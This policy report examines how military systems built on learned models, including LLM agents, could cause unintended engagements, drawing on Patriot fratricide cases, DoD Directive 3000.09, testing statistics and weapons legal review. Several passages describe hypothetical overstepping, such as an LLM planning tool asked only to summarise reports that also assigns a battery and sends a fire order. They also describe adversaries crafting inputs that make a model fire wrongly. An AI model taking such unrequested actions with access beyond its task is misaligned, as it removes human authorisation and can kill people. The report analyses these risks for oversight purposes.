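# Preventing Uncommanded Engagements by Military Systems Built on Learned Models

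## What counts as an engagement nobody ordered

On the night of 22 March 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait fired at a radar track that their display marked as an enemy missile heading straight for them. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, and the missile killed both crew members aboard the aircraft. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and followed their rules of engagement, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

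An engagement is the use of force by a weapon system against a particular target. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy directive, defines an "unintended engagement" as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. An uncommanded engagement is an unintended engagement that the system began without an operator's order. The loss of the Tornado was unintended but not uncommanded, because a person gave the order. It was also fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces.

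Most of the experience with weapons that can fire unaided comes from air defence. Engineers built the first automatic system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, and at least 89 countries owned automatic air-defence systems by the count in SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute. The newer element is the learned model, software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written out by engineers. Armed forces are adding such models to weapons, and also to command tools, the software that helps a headquarters see the situation, propose targets, match weapons to them or draft orders. Militaries are adopting AI decision aids in growing numbers, the United States in its war against Iran among them, as Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?*

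### From detection to firing

The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence divides an engagement into six stages: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The "engage" stage covers both the order to attack and the attack itself. Anyone who wants to know who started an engagement has to separate the order from the attack, which gives a slightly different sequence: detect, track, identify, select, authorise, fire, and assess.

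Detection and tracking are automated. A radar sends out radio signals and picks up the echoes, and a computer joins successive echoes from one object into a track, which records the object's position, speed and assigned identity. Russia's S-400 can reportedly follow more than 300 objects at once. Even at this stage, interference can produce a false track where there is no object.

Identification is harder, and machines do much of it with little information. Air-defence systems rely mostly on trajectory and speed. The computer of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships at close range, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path will hit the defended point, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set speed range, which the crew can adjust. Crews also load known flight paths into such systems and mark zones where it is safe to shoot,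 to protect civilian and friendly aircraft.

Many of the larger systems add identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. SIPRI notes that in practice IFF can positively identify only friends. A missing reply does not show that a target is hostile, because a friendly jet with a dead transponder also sends none. The Patriot's computer nonetheless treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about.

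Selecting a target means picking out a particular object or group to engage. A machine can also do this alone. Close-in guns generally select the most imminent threat first. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and uses that to determine whether an interceptor is worth launching. A person can also select the target, using the machine's ranking as advice.

Weapons differ in whether a human must authorise each engagement. The U.S. Army uses the term "kill chain" for the linked commanders who can give that authorisation. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only after an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, objects that automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that it gives operators few chances to influence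 the computer once it is running. The Army now requires crews to engage aircraft manually, but crews typically leave ballistic missiles to the automatic mode, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank may have to react within milliseconds, which leaves no time for approval, so the last human decision is to switch them on.

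Firing can follow within seconds; Britain's Rapier took six seconds from detection to launch. Human control sometimes continues after launch. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight, but a Stinger guides itself once it has left the tube. The last step is assessment. Under the method that the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, a person or the system itself checks whether the target is destroyed, and if it is not, another shot follows if time allows. A false judgement at this step can start a second engagement.

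### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

US policy sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous system whose operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the more familiar phrases "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for weapons that need no supervision.

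A semi-autonomous weapon may track, identify and prioritise targets and time the shot itself, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The Department of Defense also specifies that an operator can select a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a target group, but not a model of aircraft. An operator who sets a battery to shoot at any anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes on radar signals) has therefore not selected a target in this sense, because the machine will make the selection when something that fits the description appears.

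The same equipment can change class when its operating mode changes. A Patriot fits the semi-autonomous definition in semi-automatic mode and the supervised autonomous definition in automatic mode. The classes also do not specify how much supervision takes place. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its designers intended. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss used "autonomous" in a different sense. It listed "autonomous" battery operation among the causes, meaning that the battery lacked direct communications with its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

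### Three routes to a wrongful engagement

A system can fire by itself at the wrong target. This happens when an operator switches on an automatic mode, accepting in advance that the machine will select targets of a certain kind, and the machine then selects something that matches its criteria but shouldn't. Hawley calls the Patriot's automatic logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The engagement is uncommanded in the sense that no operator ordered that shot, though an operator did delegate the shooting.

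A person can fire because the system has shown a false picture, as in the Tornado case. Human approval does not protect against this, because the person approves what the display shows. Researchers often explain such errors by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction from the machine, and use the Patriot as their example of commission. But individual psychology only partly explains these errors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. A crew with one minute, a false symbol and no wider view of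 the airspace also has little to check the machine against.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Accounts differ on the Patriot's other fatal shootdown of 2003, that of a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley describes a battery that fired automatically once its launchers came to ready, but according to a Center for Naval Analyses report cited by Brookings, an operator approved the machine's recommendation. The engagement was uncommanded only on Hawley's account.

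Finally, software can start an action that nobody requested. In a hypothetical case built from existing components, a staff officer asks a command tool to summarise reports of enemy movement, and the tool also assigns a battery to one of the reported positions and sends the order. If the battery fires, it does so because of a step that nobody requested or delegated. This differs from a Patriot failure in automatic mode, where the crew has delegated a defined job and the machine does it badly. An unrequested action requires software that can choose its own intermediate steps and is connected to systems that carry them out. A large language model (LLM), a learned model that reads and writes text, can do this when it is set up as an agent that can call other programs to act.

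The official term, "unintended engagement," covers all three routes because it applies whenever force falls on something that commanders or operators did not intend to target, regardless of who or what began the action. The Department of Defense's definition of "failure" also covers a range of causes, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors, enemy jamming and decoys, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under the same definition, reducing failure means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. This is different from achieving the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing.

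This breadth is sensible because a manufacturer cannot escape it by pointing out that a soldier pressed the button. But it groups together failures that need different remedies. Narrower firing criteria help when a machine shoots at the wrong thing, and better displays and data links help when a crew has a false picture of the situation. Neither does much about software that takes an unrequested step, where the natural remedy is to limit what the software can set in motion. The directive's duties also apply only to weapon systems, so a command tool may fall outside them. In a separate report on AI decision-support systems, SIPRI gives governments three options: bring these tools into the existing processes for autonomous weapons, set up a dedicated track for them, or make no targeted response.

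### Written rules and learned behaviour

According to SIPRI, the Phalanx fires on an object only if its range is shrinking, its predicted path meets the defended point, and its speed $v$ satisfies $v_{min} \le v \le v_{max}$. An engineer can read that rule, work out which objects will satisfy it, and test the edge cases. CEPA, a think tank, describes programmed systems of this type as largely predictable in the uncluttered settings they are intended for, and adds that operators can change the rules.

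Rules do fail, but a fault is easier to repair when people can read the rule that caused it. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far too broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board could find the rule, explain why the aircraft had satisfied it, and recommend tighter criteria. Understanding a fault doesn't guarantee that somebody will repair it in time, however. In an earlier Patriot fault, the system tracked missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), specialists understood the cause and had written a software patch, but the upgrade got no priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without a restart.

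A learned model has no such rule. It computes an output $y = f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input, such as an image or a page of text, and $\theta$ is a list of numbers, billions of them in a large language model. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the training examples well on average. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but nobody writes the line that makes the model call one object a missile and another a jet. Engineers cannot tell from the code how the model will behave, because the code mostly describes how to multiply and add the numbers. Researchers can probe the numbers for patterns and test the model on many inputs, but neither method gives them the complete statement of conditions that the Phalanx rule provides.

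Good average performance on the examples also does not show how the model will handle inputs unlike them. Such inputs are common in war. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, whom Brookings quotes, argues that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample of data on which developers build and verify a system. An enemy also has reason to use decoys and disguises to make inputs differ even more from that data. The model still returns an answer when an input is unfamiliar, often in the same form and with the same apparent confidence as a sound one, so the operator may see no sign that the input is unfamiliar.

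Updates are also harder to check in a learned model. Raising $v_{max}$ in the Phalanx rule changes only how the system treats objects just above the old limit. Retraining a model to stop mistaking one type of jet for a missile changes $\theta$, and every output depends on $\theta$, so the correction can also alter outputs for objects the engineers weren't considering. Large hand-written programs can also break in unexpected places after a change, but engineers can trace which lines they altered and what depends on them. With a learned model, they have to retest broadly, and the tests may still miss the outputs that changed. The Congressional Research Service interprets the directive as requiring renewed testing when machine learning changes a weapon's operating state.

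*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is fielded. The second claim goes too far, because the Army changed how crews use the Patriot long after it entered service, and the restriction to manual fire against aircraft is a real change in oversight. The first claim is more persuasive for learned models, since no amount of operator training will let someone see a rule that does not exist in readable form.

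With an LLM agent, it is also uncertain what the software will do next. A model that classifies radar tracks can attach a wrong label, but the label has no effect until a person or another system acts on it. An agent interprets a request written in ordinary language, breaks it into steps and calls other programs to carry them out. No engineer has listed in advance which steps a given request permits. If the agent can only submit drafts to an officer, a bad step produces a bad draft, and the danger is that the officer approves it. If another program accepts the agent's output as an order, the authorisation step may have disappeared without anyone deciding to remove it.

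## What the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a document of about two dozen pages, is the main basis of American policy on weapons that can fire unaided. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. A former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, called it the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. A change in 2017 only updated titles and references. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the January 2023 reissue was the first major update.

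The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the reissue partly to a routine requirement to renew directives within certain periods and partly to a decade of changes in the department and the world. The former official, whose office rewrote the directive, adds that people had misread the 2012 text in opposite ways. Campaigners suspected the Pentagon of hoarding killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine had also shown that jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted aircraft, which gives armed forces a reason to want weapons that can keep operating without a link.

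### Whether the 2023 text is still in force

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a review every year after that. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service explains.) The memorandum did not amend or cancel any part of the directive, so the 2023 text stays in force until the department replaces it.

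The deadline fell on 3 September. In August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed 3000.09 with its 2023 date and no changes. The 2023 text is the latest version that can be confirmed. The press seems not to have reported a new version by early December, but that is weak evidence that none was issued, so anyone who has to comply with the directive should check the list.

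The order calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires all AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. That standard would be hard to meet with a learned model, and it is stricter than the 2023 directive's, under which testers check that AI is robust "according to design requirements".

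Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that 90 days was long enough for adequate analysis. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire against American troops. He also warned that an adversary has a motive to trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident, because the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a host country as a result.

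The directive also matters more than it did a year ago, because restrictions set by suppliers are disappearing. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The June order requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. If suppliers can no longer rule out a use by contract, only the law and the department's own policy can restrict it.

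### How much failure is acceptable

Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive define failure to include a merely perceived loss of function. Only the 2023 version includes the clause about reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The Department of Defense wrote in 2012 that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that systems work as anticipated, but in 2023 it required only that these measures provide "sufficient confidence" that systems would do so.

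The newer wording is more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will never hit the wrong thing. But its effect depends on what level of risk somebody accepts, and the directive doesn't give a number. The Department of Defense's under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The standard of testing has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so the thresholds could reasonably differ widely between weapons. A ship may be lost if its gun holds fire against a real missile, but very little is lost when a munition passes over a truck that might not be a target. The directive doesn't require the department to publish these thresholds.

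### The duty to stop or ask

A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version of the directive included only the time limit.

Suppose a commander releases a munition to search a five-by-five-kilometre square for twenty minutes. A clock and a satellite navigation receiver are enough to detect that it has passed either limit, and it can then query the operator or crash into empty ground. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the munition can comply with the directive only by ending the engagement.

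This duty limits where and when an error can happen, but it does much less to prevent mistaken identity. The Tornado that a Patriot destroyed in 2003 was in the airspace the battery was defending, and the missile reached it within seconds, so no limit of time or place would have stopped the shot. A system can stop when an identification is uncertain only if it can measure that uncertainty, and a learned model's apparent confidence is a poor measure of it.

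The 2023 version dropped a related rule. The 2012 version had required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that the weapon would not start selecting its own targets after losing communications. Arguably the definitions still cover this case, because a weapon designed to select its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and needs the approvals that go with it. But such a design now only needs review, whereas the old rule prohibited it.

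### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Formal development starts fairly late, after a preliminary design review in most programmes, so engineers can build and try early versions before the senior officials review them. Fielding covers any operational use, so even a prototype needs the second approval before such use.

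At the first review, officials verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon's selection logic and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second review, they need test results. They also verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use, and that engineers have shown in tests that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fixing a learned model calls for broad retesting, so a quick fix is only useful if the retesting is quick too.

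Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again against materiel only;
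- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel.

The Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed craft in 2023, along with an allowance for networked defence, in which the weapon is located away from the base it protects.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". A working group of Pentagon offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency requests it. The missing definition matters most for learned models. If engineers retrain a target recogniser on new images, every numerical parameter may change while the program code stays the same. Engineers could disagree in good faith about whether the result is the same algorithm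 with new data or a different weapon.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 directive did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review, but the 2023 version drops that exception. The change probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph outside the waiver still requires the services to ensure legal reviews of the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they buy or modify. The waiver does not cover the testing rules either.

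Outsiders know very little about how often the department conducts senior reviews or waives them. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. The publication suggested that either no proposed weapon had the traits that trigger a review or those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since enacted a section on notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Legislators should learn more as a result, though the public may not.

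### Testing for behaviour nobody planned

The testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Tests must take place in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 version attributed such behaviour to the effects of a complex environment on the system. For example, two well-tested functions can interact badly in a situation that nobody wrote a test for.

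After the first round of operational testing, software changes must be tested to confirm that the critical safety features still work. Under the directive, changes to the state transition matrix may also require fresh operational tests of the whole system. This matrix records which operating states the system can move between, where an operating state is a variable, or a list of variables, that reflects the system's status. A simple battery might have four states: standby, tracking, awaiting approval and firing. Let $T_{ij}=1$ if the battery can go directly from state $i$ to state $j$, and $0$ otherwise. In semi-automatic mode, the entry from tracking to firing must be $0$, so that every path to a launch runs through approval. If a software update changes that entry to $1$, the battery can fire without approval, and an engineer can find the fault by inspecting the matrix.

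This method works well for software with a small number of modes, but not inside a large language model, whose behaviour depends on all the text it has received. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive $50{,}000^{100}\approx 10^{470}$ different inputs of just 100 fragments, and no tester can list the transitions between them. Engineers can still apply the matrix to the software connected to the model by listing the commands it will accept from the model and confirming that none leads to a launch without approval. This checks whether a bad judgment by the model could set off a weapon, although it does not assess the judgment itself.

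The 2023 version also made retesting depend more on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the testing of weapons under combat-like conditions. The 2012 version required testing of each new or revised operating state, while the 2023 version requires it "as directed by" that office.

### Three systems on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a proposed weapon needs the senior reviews. Its four questions largely follow the exemptions, and a yes to any of them means the weapon does not need the reviews.

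For example, a missile-defence battery that protects an air base, with an automatic mode and a crew who can stop it, does not need senior review. The automatic mode means the battery is not purely semi-autonomous, so the first exemption does not apply unless an earlier approval already covers the battery. The second applies because operators supervise the battery, it defends an installation with people in it, and it shoots at missiles that arrive with little warning. The department must document that the battery is exempt before development and again before fielding. The battery still needs testing, a legal review, trained operators and a display they can readily understand.

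This exemption is understandable, because people may be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles one at a time. But it covers the class of weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly aircrew. Limiting the exemption to materiel targets does not clearly help, because an aircraft is materiel and nothing in the exemption distinguishes a crewed aircraft from a missile.

Suppose a loitering munition, a small explosive aircraft that circles an area until it finds something to hit, uses a learned model to recognise targets in its camera images. If the model only points out vehicles and the operator chooses one, the munition is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If the operator sends it to hit any air-defence radar it can find, the munition selects the target, because a type of target does not count as a specific target group. The munition is then an autonomous weapon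 used for attack, which no exemption covers, so it needs approval before development and again before fielding. A munition that offers both modes also needs these approvals, even if its owner plans to use the autonomous mode rarely. If engineers later add a new kind of target to the training data, the question of whether the system has changed substantially comes up again.

The boundary between the two modes is less clear than it appears in the flow chart. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), published on the legal site Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the attack begins as semi-autonomous. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones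 search the area for individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that a person selected those targets. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

The third system is an LLM planning tool that reads intelligence reports, proposes targets and drafts orders for a staff officer. The flow chart starts from a proposed weapon, so it may not cover the tool at all. In 2023 the department excluded "systems that are not weapon systems" from the directive. If that exclusion covers the tool, 3000.09 does not require it to stop or seek operator input, to be tested for emergent behaviour or to have senior approval. Other rules still apply. The June 2026 order requires testing of all AI that the national security agencies adopt, and calls for a separate policy on AI in national security systems.

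### Connecting the planning tool to a weapon

The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "weapon system" as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services, personnel and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. Software can fall within that definition, depending on what it is connected to.

If an officer reads the tool's draft and enters an order in a separate system, the tool is outside the weapon system. The officer has selected the target, at least formally, and the weapon used is semi-autonomous. If the tool instead passes coordinates straight to a launcher and a soldier approves each strike on a screen, the tool and launcher together look like one semi-autonomous weapon system. That system still needs no senior review, but the rules on testing, displays and operator training should apply to all of it, including the language model.

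If a planning tool can send a rocket launcher an order that nobody has to approve, the two together can select and engage a target without further human intervention, which is the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The directive explicitly includes existing weapons that are modified to become autonomous. Connecting the tool to the launcher, even with a few lines of software, can therefore in principle require approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

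The directive's wording makes some weapons difficult to classify. It defines an autonomous weapon system by what the system "can" do, but a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended" to do. Suppose a contractor gives the planning tool access to a launcher's network so that it can read ammunition levels, and the same access also lets it send fire missions. The tool can now select targets, though nobody intended it to, so the system satisfies both definitions. Because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intention, a programme office could claim it in good faith. But intention is a poor guide to what a language model might do without being asked. It would be safer to classify a weapon by what its software can command.

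Several people want the policy to cover this area. Tan notes that the current definitions leave unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions fall, and suggests that the rewrite should settle it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues for treating the software that links detection to firing as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change". The extension would cover tools before anyone connects them to a launcher. The drawback is that much harmless staff software might have to pass through a process designed for missiles, unless the drafters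 define mission planning narrowly.

### What "sufficient confidence" demands

Although the directive has no number for sufficient confidence, basic statistics show how much testing a given number would take. Let $p$ be the probability that a weapon wrongly engages in one encounter with something it should leave alone. In $n$ independent trials, the probability of seeing no wrongful engagement at all is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen none can ask how large $p$ could be before such a clean record became unlikely, say with a probability of only 5 per cent:

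$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and $3/n$ is the upper 95 per cent confidence bound. After a hundred clean trials, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound becomes roughly $4.7/n$, and they need about 47,000 trials for the same bound.

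A maximum error rate of one in 10,000 is a modest requirement. If a force's batteries encounter friendly aircraft 10,000 times during a campaign, that rate still gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful engagement.

Testing for mistaken identity doesn't require live fire, so nobody would need to fire 30,000 missiles. A battery could track ordinary air traffic with its launchers disconnected and log every aircraft it would have shot at, and simulators can run thousands of engagements overnight. The difficulty is in the assumptions behind the formula.

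One of these is independence. Suppose a simulator produces 30,000 runs by making 100 small variations on each of 300 scenarios. If an error depends mainly on the scenario, the runs provide little more information than 300 trials, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100. The trials also have to resemble combat, because the bound applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. Months of watching airliners would reveal little about how the system would behave on a night with enemy missiles and dozens of friendly jets in the air, some with dead transponders.

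The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. A retrained model is a new system with a new $p$, so strictly speaking its count of trials restarts at zero. Engineers can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but that is harder to show for a learned model than for hand-written rules. A supplier that updates its model every few months would have to run 30,000 realistic trials for each update.

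The directive also requires systems to work against "adaptive adversaries", which is harder to test because $p$ is an average over the inputs the testers happened to try. If one input in a million makes the weapon fire at the wrong thing, random testing will almost certainly miss it. An opponent who discovers that input can present it at will, and the error rate could then be close to 1. Testers can help by actively searching for such inputs, but failing to find any does not yield a bound like $3/n$.

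For these reasons, trials alone can hardly give sufficient confidence that an error rate is very low. A few hundred successful trials, on their own, show only that the rate is below about 1 per cent under the conditions of those trials. Confidence also has to come from design, for instance from a physical switch that prevents launch whatever the software does. The directive allows for this by requiring safety mechanisms and human controls as well as tests.

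### Critics and defenders

Most criticism of the directive starts with the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which neither version defines. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, thinks the standard is too weak and that a national policy cannot replace binding law. Tan finds "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous, and notes that in 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations described the Pentagon's phrase as deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting.

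The diplomats' case for a flexible standard is reasonable. A sailor who switches on a close-in gun and a pilot who chooses a building to bomb cannot exercise judgment in the same way, so a single rule would be useless for one of them. But someone has to record what a flexible standard meant in a particular case. Reviewers presumably decide that for each weapon, but the department does not discuss individual reviews, so nobody outside it can tell whether the standard has ever blocked a weapon.

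Another complaint is that the directive permits too much. Its defenders largely agree that it is permissive but deny that this is a fault. An article in Lawfare, a site on national security law, stresses that the policy neither bans nor authorises any type of weapon and only determines when one needs an extra layer of review. This is correct, though often misunderstood. Under the policy, an autonomous weapon designed to target people can go ahead if three officials approve it. A better-written review process won't satisfy anyone who wants certain weapons banned whatever the safeguards. Preventing accidents is a separate concern, for which the extra review is worth having if weapons reach the officials and they examine the evidence.

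The policy is also easy to change, because the department wrote it and can revise it. The president gave the department 90 days to do so. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this once obscure document became central to a Washington dispute over whether the government has adequate guardrails for AI in bombing. Several members of Congress have responded by trying to put parts of it into law.

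### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026, five days after the presidential order. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into statute. The department could then no longer drop the reviews by reissuing its own policy. The text largely follows a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

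The draft is more specific than the directive about what human judgment involves. It requires that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The record-keeping requirement would help investigators most, since accounts of one Patriot shootdown still differ on whether a person approved the shot. It will be difficult for a learned model to meet, because a log of the model's inputs and outputs is not a record of its logic.

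The committee would also set up a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they give earlier warning. To calculate an error rate, the repository would also need to record how many encounters went well, because ten wrongful target identifications in a hundred encounters would call for a very different response from ten in a million.

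None of this was law on 3 December 2026, when Congress was still weighing what to put in the defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026). The House committee's extension to mission planning and the Senate committee's framework are different proposals, and a final bill could include both, one or neither.

The Senate draft would give much of the work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who would have to ensure that systems function as anticipated in realistic conditions and against adaptive adversaries. That office also decides when a changed weapon needs retesting, and each retrained model may need thousands of new trials. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress refuses the cut, it will take effect just as the department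 tries to field learned models faster.

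## What legal reviews of new weapons can catch

Most states have accepted a legal duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The duty applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that make them, so a government that imports a drone cannot simply rely on the exporter's legal review. The article does not prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish their findings.

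Nobody knows how many of the Protocol's 174 parties review new weapons, since they don't have to report their reviews, but surveys have usually found only ten to twenty states with a known procedure. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Ukraine's delegate said that some parties have no procedure while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Few states compare their review methods. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarises a meeting in Sydney that drew experts from eight states.

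The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon ordered legal reviews of weapons in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, for reasons that do not depend on the treaty. American forces must obey customary law and the treaties the country has joined, and finding an unlawful feature in a prototype is cheaper than finding it in a weapon that troops already carry. Department-wide directives on acquisition and the law of war now require these reviews for weapons in general, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

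### How a review proceeds

*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, is the usual handbook for these reviews. Military lawyers could follow it to review a loitering munition that uses a learned model to find enemy air-defence radars.

Reviewers first check whether the weapon is specifically banned. International law prohibits chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers, and many states have also given up anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No treaty bans a weapon for selecting its own targets, so a munition that does this passes this check unless its warhead is illegal.

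The lawyers then consider whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries worse than any military purpose requires. The answer depends on what the warhead does to a human body. It would be the same if that warhead were on a missile steered by a person, so the learned model hardly matters here.

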